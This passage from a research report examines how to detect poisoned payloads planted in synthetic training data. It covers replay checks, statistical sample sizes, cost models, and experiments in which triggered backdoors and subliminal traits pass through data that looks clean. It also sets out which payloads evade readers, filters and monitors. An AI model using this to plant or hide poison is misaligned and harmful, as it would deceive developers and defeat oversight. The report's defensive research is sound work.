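At that background flag rate, a run of one million outputs would produce far too many flags to review. Reviewers could raise the threshold after measuring flag rates on an unchanged generator, but they would then miss some payloads. Repeatable arithmetic is a better solution, because an untampered output should then match its replay exactly, so even one mismatched token is worth investigating. The faster single-pass check also requires kernels that give the same result whether they process a whole text at once or one token at a time. Thinking Machines Lab designed its attention kernel, which handles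 the model's use of earlier words, to do this.

### What a matching replay establishes

A replay can expose text that someone inserted into an output, or swapped for the original, after the generator wrote it. It can also expose an undeclared change to the generator between approval and the run. Karvonen and colleagues audited five commercial services that ran Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero. Two services differed from the trusted copy, apparently in part because they used an older system prompt and conversation format. A hidden edit to a generator's prompt could show up in the same way, at least in the outputs it affects.

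Replay cannot detect a payload that was already in the approved prompt or weights. Suppose a developer's colleague fine-tunes a generator to put payloads in texts about banking, and a reviewer approves it. The trusted copy has the same weights, so it writes the same payloads when given the same prompts and seeds, and the comparison finds no differences. The match shows that the approved generator wrote the run, but reviewers would need other evidence that the generator was clean.

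Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a way for a company to prove that a response came from a particular model and hidden prompt without revealing either. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and prompt beforehand, and each proof shows that a response is consistent with it. Song's security analysis assumes that the company may have chosen a malicious configuration, so a valid proof doesn't mean the configuration is safe. At its default settings, the scheme also tolerates replacing just under half of a response's tokens, far more than a small payload would need.

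How much a replay can reveal about a changed generator depends on what the developer declared. If the developer declared a new template, reviewers can put it into a trusted copy of the old model and replay the new outputs with the same seeds. A mismatch then points to something undeclared, such as altered weights, and reviewers can see which outputs it affected. They still have to read the template, since both copies contain it. If the developer declared new weights, there is usually no independent trusted copy. Replaying with the old weights would produce mismatches even if the change were honest, and replaying with the new weights would reproduce any payload they contain.

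Replay can also miss poison that comes from source documents. A generator that rephrases web pages may copy a payload from a poisoned page, and a replay that starts from the same page will copy it too. Replay also won't show that someone altered a filter to keep outputs it should have dropped, because every remaining output will still match.

To check the filter, reviewers have to rerun it on everything the generator wrote, including rejected outputs. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a system for producing synthetic data, remarks that such data is "selected, not merely generated" and recommends keeping the prompts, model names, validation scores and dropped examples. To make the run replayable, a developer would also have to record the sampling settings, random seeds, software versions and type of GPU. It would be sensible to assign the seeds by a fixed rule, such as one based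 on each output's number in the run, so that nobody can try several seeds and keep the result they prefer.

A reviewer needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed to replay an output. A customer of a closed commercial service usually has only their own part of the prompt, so developers who write synthetic data with such a service would have to rely on the provider to check its outputs. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested their method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, but they expect it to work if the server records how it chose each token.

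### Replaying a sample or the whole run

Reviewers who replay only a sample can catch the poisoning only if the sample includes a poisoned output. If someone inserted 250 payloads into the finished run of one million outputs, replaying 12,000 outputs chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one payload, the same as reading them, but only if the replay recognized every payload. Karvonen and colleagues say that small random samples are enough in practice, but they mean for faults that affect outputs consistently.

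Replay has an advantage over reading, even when only a sample is checked. A reader or detector may miss whole kinds of payload, but an exact replay compares the text with what the generator should have written, so its sensitivity to inserted text should be close to 100% for every kind of payload. Mismatches are also easier to adjudicate, because the reviewer can see which tokens differ.

Reviewers who replay the whole run don't depend on a sample happening to include a poisoned output. They also don't need to estimate how many payloads an attacker would plant, because even a single altered output will fail to match. If checking is 3 to 5 times as fast as generating, the replay would take a fifth to a third of the original computing time, before any slowdown from repeatable arithmetic (own calculation).

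Alternatively, reviewers could regenerate the whole run with the trusted copy, and the developer could train on this second version. This would cost roughly as much as the original generation. It would remove anything inserted into the first version, even if nobody compared the two, but any payload in the approved prompt, the weights or the source documents would remain.

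## Whether a payload can be told apart from ordinary variation

If the developer has declared new weights, a replay won't expose a payload in the sample, so reviewers have to distinguish it from ordinary variation in the generator's text. Depending on what the payload looks like, that takes from 12,000 outputs to more than the whole run contains.

### Measuring the noise floor

Reviewers measure the noise floor by repeating an A/A comparison many times. Each time, they draw two samples of n outputs from the old generator and apply the detector or statistic they plan to use. They set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the A/A differences exceed, and an A/B difference above it raises an alarm. The test is one-sided, so only an increase in suspicious features can raise an alarm.

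For example, suppose a detector flags every payload and 1% of clean outputs. A clean sample of 12,000 gives about 120 false flags, and the difference in flags between two such samples has a standard deviation of about 15. The threshold for an alarm is about 25 extra flags. In the running example, the new sample contains three payloads on average, so the test raises an alarm about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% for a clean generator (own calculations).

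Nineteen A/A comparisons are enough for a valid test at the 5% level. If the new generator behaves like the old one, its difference is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so it has a one-in-twenty chance of being the largest. But a threshold based on so few values is unstable, and more repetitions make it more stable. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions and note that the alternative, a permutation test, may have less power.

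*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count in visual tasks, ran each of 18 combinations of model and condition three times before comparing any of them. Three repeats give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate (own calculation). *DecoyCount* therefore pooled all 18 combinations and got a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points. It treated two single runs as different only if they were at least about 1.9 points apart (1.96 × √2 × 0.70, where the √2 accounts for noise in both runs). However, the spread varied thirteenfold between combinations, so a threshold measured on one prompt template may be wrong for another.

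The A/A samples should also come from different times and servers. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) based its noise floor on two runs, between which 5.37% of the answers changed. It notes that a temporary service fault during one run would have looked the same as ordinary noise. Reusing the same prompts doesn't remove the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions.

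An A/A comparison measures the variation in an unchanged generator, but a legitimate edit adds more. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 150 tasks that required calling a software tool. At a temperature of zero, the difference in score between two repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 0.28 to 1.1 points. They then made trivial edits to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average scores moved by at most about two points, but many individual tasks switched between success and failure.

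They estimate that these edits cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns do. That ratio seems too high, because it appears to compare the spread across individual tasks with the spread across whole-test averages. The results do clearly show the switching, which matters to a reviewer who compares outputs one by one. Reviewers could allow for it by making a few harmless edits to the old generator and measuring how far those move the statistic. That would give a more realistic floor for a small declared edit, though not for a new model.

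### Sample sizes for three kinds of payload

The table gives the number of outputs needed from each generator for three kinds of payload. All figures are for 250 payloads, 5% one-sided significance and 95% power, and they leave out the effects of any declared change (own calculations).

| What the payload looks like | Run of 1 million | Run of 10 million | Run of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognize it on sight | 12,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
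| An unknown phrase repeats across payloads | 135,000 | 1.35 million | 13.5 million |
| A feature of 1% of clean outputs becomes slightly more common | 3.5 million | 340 million | 34 billion |

The first row repeats the detection formula, which applies when a single output is enough to identify the payload. Ordinary variation would not produce a tutorial that tells readers to send their passwords to a stranger, so the noise floor is zero and reviewers don't need old outputs for comparison.

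### An unknown phrase that repeats

Payloads may look harmless individually but share a phrase, such as a trigger, that the old generator never uses. Reviewers who don't know the phrase can count every phrase in both generators' samples and look for any that appear only in the new generator's sample.

Some phrases will do so by luck. If the two generators use a phrase equally often and the samples are the same size, each copy is as likely to land in one sample as in the other. The chance that all c copies land on the new side is 2^−c, the same as the chance of c heads in a row. With a million candidate phrases, reviewers need

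1,000,000 × 2^−c ≤ 0.05,

which first holds at c = 25. At 24 copies, the chance that at least one innocent phrase would pass is still about 6%.

The number of payloads varies from sample to sample, so the average has to be higher than 25. For a 95% chance of at least 25 payloads, the average needs to be about 34, which takes roughly 135,000 outputs (34 × 4,000). Reviewers need the same number of outputs from the old generator (own calculations).

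Searching a billion candidate phrases instead of a million would raise the number of copies needed only from 25 to 35, and the sample to about 181,000. Extra old outputs reduce the number of new ones needed, and a developer may already have them from earlier runs. If the old sample is nine times as large as the new one, each copy of a phrase whose frequency hasn't changed has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the new sample. Eight copies are then enough, and reviewers need about 53,000 new outputs and 473,000 old ones (own calculations).

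In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a simple filter that compares how often each word appears in a suspect dataset and in a reference dataset. The filter caught every example in a published set of poisoned examples that all contained the same nonsense word, and it flagged no clean examples.

The calculation assumes that occurrences of a phrase are independent. If one source document about a rare bird goes through ten templates, the bird's name may appear ten times in one generator's output without any poisoning. Giving both generators the same source documents reduces this problem, as does counting a phrase only once per source document.

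A declared change is harder to handle because it introduces new phrases of its own. After the switch from SmolLM2 to Qwen 3 described earlier, the list of new phrases would be long, with the openings Qwen 3 uses most at the top. Somebody would have to read the list and decide which phrases the change explains, though they would read each phrase only once, however many outputs contained it. The method also finds nothing if the payloads have no wording in common.

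### A feature that becomes slightly more common

A payload might only increase the rate of something that clean outputs already do. For example, 1% of an honest generator's programming tutorials might contain an unsafe line by mistake. If someone adds 250 more such tutorials to the run, the share rises from 1% to 1.025%, and nothing distinguishes the deliberate ones from the accidents.

Let b be the share of clean outputs with the feature. The difference between the two sample shares has a variance of

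[b(1 − b) + (b + p)(1 − b − p)] / n.

For 5% one-sided significance, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For 95% power, the true difference, p, has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. Setting p equal to 3.29 standard deviations and squaring both sides gives

n ≈ 10.8 × [b(1 − b) + (b + p)(1 − b − p)] / p².

With b = 1% and p = 0.025%, n is about 3.5 million outputs from each generator, but the run has only one million. Comparing the entire run with a million old outputs would give reviewers about a 55% chance of an alarm (own calculations).

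When the payload count is fixed, p is k/N, so 1/p² is N²/k². A run ten times as long needs a sample 100 times as large, which is also a larger share of the run. With 250 payloads and b = 1%, the required sample fits inside the run only if the run has fewer than about 280,000 outputs. A rarer feature needs a smaller sample. If b were 0.1%, the sample for the running example would fall to about 390,000 (own calculations).

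### How adjudication helps

A reviewer who only counts flags can't tell false flags from true ones, so they need a sample large enough to distinguish a small excess of flags from random variation. Adjudication avoids this because someone reads each flagged output and decides what it contains. If payloads are recognizable on a close reading, the sample only has to contain one, which reduces the required sample from millions of outputs to about 12,000.

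Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor for their tool-call backdoor. A small classifier labels each command safe, suspicious or critical in about four milliseconds. A language model, the judge, then checks the conversation around each critical command to determine whether the user's request justified it. They tested several versions of the monitor on 10,007 commands, and the results show how the second check changes the number of false flags. As an illustration, the last column applies their false-positive rates to 12,000 outputs from the running example (own calculations).

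| Version | Payloads caught | Clean commands flagged | False flags in 12,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 1,960 |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% | 208 |
| With a judge from OpenAI (gpt-5-nano) | 100% | 0.67% | 80 |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 88 |

With the 2-billion-parameter judge, reviewers would read about 211 flagged outputs, three of them poisoned. If they only counted the flags, they would need about 5.9 million outputs from each generator to reach the same power (own calculations).

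The smallest judge let through two payloads that the classifier had already caught. In a two-stage check like this, overall sensitivity, s, is the first stage's sensitivity multiplied by the second's. If a detector catches 80% of payloads and the people who read its flags recognize 90% of those, s is 72%, and the sample has to grow from 12,000 to about 16,600 (own calculation). People who see about 70 false flags for every real one may well become careless.

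The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about other payloads, because every malicious command in the test was the same. The monitor recognized that one command in many different conversations. It's encouraging that the classifier hadn't seen the command in training, but Pallakonda and colleagues leave open how well it would detect varied payloads. Commands are also easier to judge than prose, because a command that uploads credentials has a definite effect.

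Adjudicators can also confirm a payload that isn't there. With 208 false flags to read, they would have to wrongly confirm fewer than one in 4,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole review at 5% (own calculation). A mistaken confirmation is less serious than this strict limit suggests, because reviewers then investigate it. They can trace the output to its template, generate more like it, and see whether the problem recurs.

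Reading the flagged outputs also avoids much of the difficulty that declared changes cause. An adjudicator judges only whether an output contains something harmful, and a new format or a shorter answer doesn't affect that.

The unsafe tutorials are still hard to classify because an adjudicator can confirm that a line is unsafe but can't tell whether someone planted it. Reviewers could search the unsafe outputs for repeated text, such as the same line or company name. Or they could filter all unsafe code out of the run without trying to separate planted code from accidents.

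### Payloads that nobody can read

Adjudication fails if the payload looks clean even on close inspection. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. For example, if a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists may acquire the same preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that standard data auditing would not catch such a signal.

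Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a payload effective even when a reader can't see it in the training examples. To produce the poisoned examples, they told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so none of the training examples contained a German word. The same model wrote the clean lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. One poisoned list begins 753, 918, 426 and one clean list begins 214, 753, 682, and neither contains any visible sign of German.

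Clarke and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 5,000 poisoned lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. The extra training didn't cause this, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German.

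Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German goes with number lists in general or with the name Michael. The model tends to associate it with the lists, which ordinary questions don't resemble. The clean lists rule out that association, leaving the name.

A second experiment used 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone gave answers typical of the 19th century to 8.1% of general questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names raised the figure to 71.9%. Another model scored the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

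Poisoned examples made up 4.8% of the number lists and 2.9% of the bird names, so random samples of about 60 and 100 respectively would each have a 95% chance of including at least one (own calculations). Reading the sample would not reveal the poisoning, and neither would reading a thousand more examples. A specialist could at least recognize an old bird name, but a search for repeated phrases would miss the names because each of the 208 appeared only about three times in the 600 examples (own calculation).

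The poisoning was easier to detect in the prompts than in the answers, because every poisoned prompt contained the name Michael and no clean prompt did. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number-list experiment, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. If an old generator's prompts never mentioned Michael, the search for repeated phrases would need about 700 prompts from each generator to pick out the name (own calculation). Reviewers would still have to work out why the name was there, and they would miss it if they examined only the answers.

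### Filters and tracing methods

Draganov and colleagues tried to filter unreadable payloads out of more realistic text. They told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and collected its short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. One surviving answer explains an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary." Models trained on the surviving answers still began to favor the subject.

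Word counts and model judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, and flagged clean data at about the same rate. One judge was given a full description of the attack, including its subject, and did little better. Draganov and colleagues say the answers look harmless to them, but they didn't formally test human readers.

A classifier trained on actual poisoned answers did slightly better. It sorted answers into five groups (clean text and four poisoned subjects) and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the answers do differ a little. How useful such a small difference is depends on how common the payloads are.

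Suppose a detector flags 30% of poisoned outputs and 20% of clean ones. If every output were poisoned, reviewers would need about 400 outputs from each generator to detect the poisoning. If 4.8% were poisoned, as in the German experiment, they would need about 150,000, and at the rate in the running example, about 5.5 billion (own calculations). Adjudication couldn't reduce these numbers, because a second reader couldn't tell which flagged outputs were poisoned.

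Another approach is to trace a model's behavior back to the training examples that caused it, by estimating how strongly each example pushes the model toward a given answer. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on number lists that passed on a liking for an animal. The best method worked well for some combinations of model and animal and failed for others, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

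The signal seems to be concentrated in a small share of the tokens, about 10% in one experiment, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Ignoring those tokens in training was usually the most effective defense, but the researchers needed several alternative versions of the teacher, each with a different preference, to find them. A reviewer who has just received a changed generator does not have those versions, and does not know which behavior to trace, which the tracing methods require.

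Reviewers could instead put questions to the model trained on the data. Draganov and colleagues did this and used a second model to judge whether anything seemed wrong. It flagged a problem in every test of models with an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

Training a small test model on a sample of the new outputs is unlikely to work either. A random sample of 12,000 outputs from the running example would contain about three payloads, too few to have taught a model anything in the experiments so far. Training only on suspicious outputs can also mislead, as the 5,000 number lists show.

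### Whether a payload can be both rare and unreadable

A payload that was both rare and undetectable by reading would defeat all the sampling methods described so far. Existing experiments have produced these two properties only separately. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues were rare, but they contained gibberish that anyone would notice. The payloads that worked and were undetectable by reading were much more common.

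The lowest shares that Clarke and colleagues report as effective are about 0.4% and 0.5%, which are 15 to 20 times the payload rate in the running example (own calculation). With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, the model answered triggered questions in German 18% of the time on average, but several repeats with the same mixture failed completely. With 400 poisoned lists, it never answered in German. With 1,500 poisoned lists and up to 400,000 clean ones, the rate peaked at between 42% and 62%. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, needed more poisoned lists. In a training set of 30,000, its rate of German answers peaked at 4.7% on average with 1,500 poisoned lists and 42.7% with 3,000.

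Clarke and colleagues also trained models for one pass over a million examples, the same number as in the running example. The models answered in German most often when about 2% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. Two percent of a million is 20,000 payloads, or 80 times 250 (own calculation).

It is less clear whether a larger run would let a smaller share succeed. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple model in which the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, is

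L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the original model's resistance to change, with illustrative values of 50 and 1,500. As clean examples accumulate, the last term shrinks toward zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, more clean data never dilutes the payload. With 250 poisoned examples and c = 1,500, L would level off at about 14% (own calculation).

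The experiments don't support that prediction at low counts. For 400 poisoned lists, the formula gives about 21% (own calculation), while the measured rate was zero. Adding clean lists to 500 poisoned ones weakened the effect once each training batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. Clarke and colleagues say their formula, which they call a simplified hypothesis, doesn't account for this. In the running example, a batch would need 4,000 outputs to contain one payload on average (own calculation). If the pattern holds, 250 unreadable payloads in a million outputs would probably do nothing at ordinary batch sizes, but the evidence comes from small models and one type of data.

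Other work doesn't fill the gap. Draganov and colleagues' results depended on the share of poisoned data, and they poisoned half of the 50,000 examples in the version with a trigger. Clarke and colleagues also cite an August 2026 online post whose author planted a hidden political bias by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 examples. The low end is 100 examples, fewer than the 250 in the running example. But the dataset was always the same size, so the post doesn't show whether 100 would still be enough among a million. The trigger was also part of the answers, where a reviewer could have seen it.

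The compliance backdoor from Tan and colleagues may be the closest to an exception. In one version, about 150 poisoned examples were enough to install it, and neither the requests nor the answers contained anything harmful. If 150 were also enough in a run of a million outputs, 100 times the size of their largest dataset, reviewers reading one output at a time could easily overlook them. The trigger would still repeat in all 150, but to find it by comparing phrases, reviewers would need about 220,000 of the million outputs and the same number from the old generator (own calculation).

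## What the check costs as runs grow

The sample sizes so far range from 12,000 to 34 billion outputs. Few people would spend more on checking a dataset than on generating it, so whether a developer would pay for a sample of a given size depends on the cost of the run.

### Prices and assumptions

The cost of a check has four parts:

cost = (outputs generated × g) + (outputs screened × m) + (flags read × h) + (days of delay × d).

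Here g is the cost of generating one output, m is the cost of screening one by machine, h is the cost of having a person read one flagged output, and d is the cost of a day's delay.

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. If outputs average 1,000 tokens, a round number nearly three times the average in FinePhrase, g is one cent. This excludes the cost of prompts. If each output rephrased a 1,000-token web page, prompts would add about 20% to the cost of generating both the run and the samples, so their relative costs would hardly change.

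Smaller models can do the screening. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. If the model reads the output and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 100-token verdict, m is $0.0002. Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol would cost 20 times as much, or $0.004 (own calculations).

Estimates of human reading time vary tenfold and are planning assumptions, not measurements. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of labeling news articles, assumes half a minute to screen a candidate text and 2.5 minutes to read a new article. It pays annotators €25 an hour, about $27 at its exchange rate. *DocHRL* (2026), a study of sorting business documents, also uses $27 an hour but assumes five minutes per document. At 2.5 minutes each, one person can read 24 flagged outputs an hour, so h is about $1.13 (own calculation).

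Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. The discount would halve every machine cost below but not the cost of human readers. List prices also change quickly, so the dollar figures will go out of date sooner than the comparison between checks. Google, for example, has announced that the batch price of input text for one of its Gemini models will double on January 1, 2027.

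### The cost for two runs

The table gives the cost of each check for runs of 1 million and 100 million outputs, each with 250 payloads (own calculations). The figures assume a detector that flags every payload and 1% of clean outputs, and they exclude delay.

| Check | Cost for 1 million outputs | Share of the run's cost | Cost for 100 million outputs | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
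| None (the run itself) | $10,000 | 100% | $1 million | 100% |
| Sample for a payload that reviewers recognize | $260 | 2.6% | $26,000 | 2.6% |
| Search for an unknown phrase that repeats across payloads | $2,700 | 27% | $270,000 | 27% |
| Comparison of flag rates, for a feature of 1% of clean outputs | $71,000 | 710% | $700 million | 70,000% |
| Screening of the whole run, with people reading every flag | $11,500 | 115% | $1.15 million | 115% |
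| The same, if a judge first clears nine flags in ten | $1,400 | 14% | $140,000 | 14% |
| Replay of the whole run | $2,000 to $3,300 | 20% to 33% | $200,000 to $330,000 | 20% to 33% |

For the smaller run, generating outputs accounts for $120 of the first check's cost, all $2,700 of the second's and $69,000 of the third's. The second figure leaves out the time people spend reading the list of new phrases, whose length depends mostly on the declared change.

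The first two checks cost the same share of both runs. If the payload count stays at 250, a run 100 times as long requires a sample 100 times as large, but the run also costs 100 times as much. The absolute cost still matters, because a developer would have to budget for a $26,000 check but probably not for a $260 one.

Comparing flag rates becomes impractical for large runs because the required sample grows with the square of the run's size. With 250 payloads, the sample is larger than the run itself once the run exceeds about 130,000 outputs. For the run of 100 million outputs, reviewers would have to generate about 69 trillion tokens, more than eight times the synthetic text used to train Trinity Large (own calculations).

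These shares depend on the payload count. If 50 payloads were enough, as they were for the compliance backdoor, the sample for a recognizable payload would amount to about 13% of the run, and the phrase search to about 135% (own calculation).

These percentages also depend on the generator's price. A developer who used Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna to write the smaller run would pay only $500. The price of human reading would stay the same, so the sample for a recognizable payload would cost about $143, or 29% of the cost of the run (own calculation). Developers who generate text cheaply on their own hardware are in a similar position.

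The replay figures assume that cost is proportional to computing time and that checking an output is 3 to 5 times as fast as writing it. The list prices are roughly consistent with this, since for the models priced here both companies charge a fifth as much for tokens read as for tokens written. Replay may also require repeatable arithmetic during the original run. If that slowed the smaller run by 30%, the average that LMSYS measured, it would add $3,000 to the run's cost (own calculation). Replay doesn't detect a payload in the approved weights or prompts, so a developer who used it might still need one of the other checks.

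By contrast, a small statistical comparison costs the same whatever the size of the run. At these prices, 250 outputs from each generator cost $5 (own calculation). Border inputs cost even less. Chauvin and colleagues found that a version of the test by Gao and colleagues cost about 30 times as much as border inputs for similar accuracy. However, these checks protect only against tampering that also changes the clean outputs.

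### Where human reading becomes the limit

Machines can screen a million outputs for $200, but at a 1% background flag rate, people would have to read 10,000 clean outputs that had been flagged. At 24 an hour, that would take about 420 hours. For the run of 100 million, it would take about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person (own calculations).

Screening a whole run costs more than generating it if the detector flags more than about 0.9% of clean outputs. Ten people could read the flagged outputs from the larger run in one 40-hour week only if the detector flagged no more than about one clean output in 10,000 (own calculations).

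The table's row with a judge assumes that 0.1% of clean outputs remain flagged, which may be optimistic. The judges that Pallakonda and colleagues tested cleared roughly 90% or more of false flags, but the starting rate was much higher, and the best judge still left 0.67% of clean commands flagged. At that rate, the smaller run would have 6,700 false flags, which would cost about $7,500 to read (own calculation).

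Sampling keeps the reading manageable, since the sample of 12,000 outputs produces about 120 false flags, which one person could read in five hours. Without a detector, reading all 12,000 would take 500 hours and cost $13,500, more than the run itself costs. Even at half a minute each, reading them would take 100 hours and cost $2,700 (own calculations).

Spotting subtle payloads may require specialists, who cost more than ordinary annotators. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* assumes €100 an hour for experts. At that rate, the cost of the sample check for the smaller run would rise from $260 to about $670 (own calculation).

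Human reading also causes most of the delay. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a training set of about 550 billion tokens to keep out dangerous biology, which took about 1.5 days on 80 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that speed, filtering the 100 billion tokens of the larger run would take about seven hours. Ten people would need more than six eight-hour days to read the 12,000 false flags from a sample of that run (own calculations).

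The cost of this delay depends on when the check takes place. During a check before approval, the developer can keep using the old generator, but a check after the run may leave the computers reserved for training idle. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* cites a rental price of $0.59 an hour for an A40, an older GPU. At that price, leaving 80 GPUs idle for a day would cost about $1,100, four times as much as the sample check for the smaller run (own calculation). The delay adds no cost if the developer can use the GPUs for other work.

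### Generating fewer outputs

A developer who has kept outputs from the old generator doesn't have to pay for them again, which halves the cost of the phrase search to $1,350 for the smaller run. With 473,000 stored outputs, reviewers need only 53,000 new ones, which cost $530, or about 5% of the run. Stored outputs don't make it practical to compare flag rates, however. Even with unlimited old outputs, reviewers would need 1.7 million new ones, costing about $18,000 (own calculations).

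Stored outputs are useful only if they come from the same kinds of prompts, source documents and settings as the new ones, and date from before anyone could have tampered with the generator. If the declared change is large, old outputs are a poor guide to what an untampered version would write, so reusing them to save money may just produce a longer list of differences that tampering didn't cause.

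Sampling the finished run requires no extra outputs, so checking the smaller run for a recognizable payload costs about $140, nearly all for human reading, instead of about $260. But if reviewers find a payload, the developer may have to discard a run that cost $10,000. Generating a test sample beforehand costs 1.2% as much as the run and catches the payload 95% of the time. On cost alone, sampling beforehand would be worthwhile if more than about 1.3% of changes were poisoned (own calculations), but sampling the finished run gives better evidence, as explained earlier.

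Reviewers can sometimes use a smaller sample by spreading it across templates. Suppose 4,000 templates each produce 250 outputs, and someone has poisoned every output from one template. A sample of one output from each template is certain to include a payload, so reviewers need 4,000 outputs instead of 12,000, and the cost falls from $260 to about $86. If the 250 payloads were a small share of one larger template's outputs, reviewers would still need close to 12,000 (own calculations). Spreading the sample is still a good idea because it costs nothing extra. In experiments by Chauvin and colleagues, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

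Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audit a fine-tuned model by concentrating on the tasks where it differs most from the original model. They compare the two models' next-token probabilities on 141 kinds of task, then collect full responses only for the three with the largest differences. They raise an alarm if the fine-tuned model uses a phrase of up to six words in at least 60% of its responses to a task and the original never uses it.

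The method was tested on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It detected planted content in a range of settings, raised few false alarms on clean models, and did best when the poisoning had worked well. A reviewer could apply the method to templates. It would suit a payload that dominates one template, but a payload in one in every 4,000 outputs across the run would be far below the 60% threshold. A large declared change could also push the poisoned template out of the top three.

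### Stopping early

Reviewers can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, instead of choosing a sample size in advance. After each output, they update the ratio of how likely the results so far would be with a payload present to how likely they would be without one. They stop once the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose reviewers know that the old generator's flag rate is exactly 1%, and want to detect a rise to 1.025%. The ratio starts at 1. Each flagged output multiplies it by 1.025, and each unflagged output multiplies it by about 0.99975. Wald's limits are

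alarm if ratio ≥ power / α, and approve if ratio ≤ (1 − power) / (1 − α),

where α is the significance level. For 95% power and a 5% significance level, reviewers raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 19 and approve the generator when it falls to 1/19.

On average, the test needs about half as many outputs as a fixed-size test. The saving is about the same when reviewers compare two generators, so comparing flag rates in the smaller run would cost about $35,000 instead of $71,000, which is still more than three times the cost of the run (own calculations). Some tests need more outputs than a fixed-size test would, so reviewers would need to budget for more than the average.

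Early stopping helps least with the easiest check, because it hardly shortens the review of a clean run. If payloads are recognizable on sight, each clean output lowers the ratio by only one part in 4,000, so it takes about 11,800 clean outputs to reach 1/19 (own calculation).

The reviewers have to set the stopping rule before they begin. If they ran an ordinary 5% test five times as the outputs came in and stopped at the first alarm, they would fail more than 10% of clean generators.

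### A cheap screen before a costly judge

Having Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol judge every output in the smaller run would cost $4,000. If Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna screens the run first and forwards 1% of outputs to the judge, the total falls to $240 (own calculations). The saving depends on how many outputs reach the judge. In the main tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, the classifier forwarded 42.9% of commands, but nearly a third of the commands were malicious. In an almost clean run, the share would be closer to 16%, and the judge would cost about $650 per million outputs (own calculations).

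O'Brien and colleagues used a first stage that needed even less computation. They searched each document for words on a blocklist and sent it to a classifier only if it contained at least two. The word search cleared about 91% of documents. The classifier read the rest, using an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

They knew which topic they wanted to remove and built the blocklist from 24,453 documents about it. A reviewer looking for an unknown payload doesn't have such a list. The first-stage screen also limits what the whole check can catch, because outputs it clears never reach the judge.

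That limit can be severe. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that resembled ordinary training data. Even the best result missed most of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.378 out of 1. If a screen caught only a third of payloads, reviewers would need three times as many outputs, and the sample check would cost about $770 for the smaller run (own calculation).

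The price of screening also depends on how much the model writes about each text. *IdeaLens* (2026), which tries to detect which ideas in long documents came from AI, had language models outline and paraphrase 1,001,145 documents. This cost $66,428 at batch prices, or about seven cents per document. A small trained model that only read and scored a document cost about $0.0005. At that price, screening the smaller run would cost $500, compared with the $200 in the cost model (own calculation).

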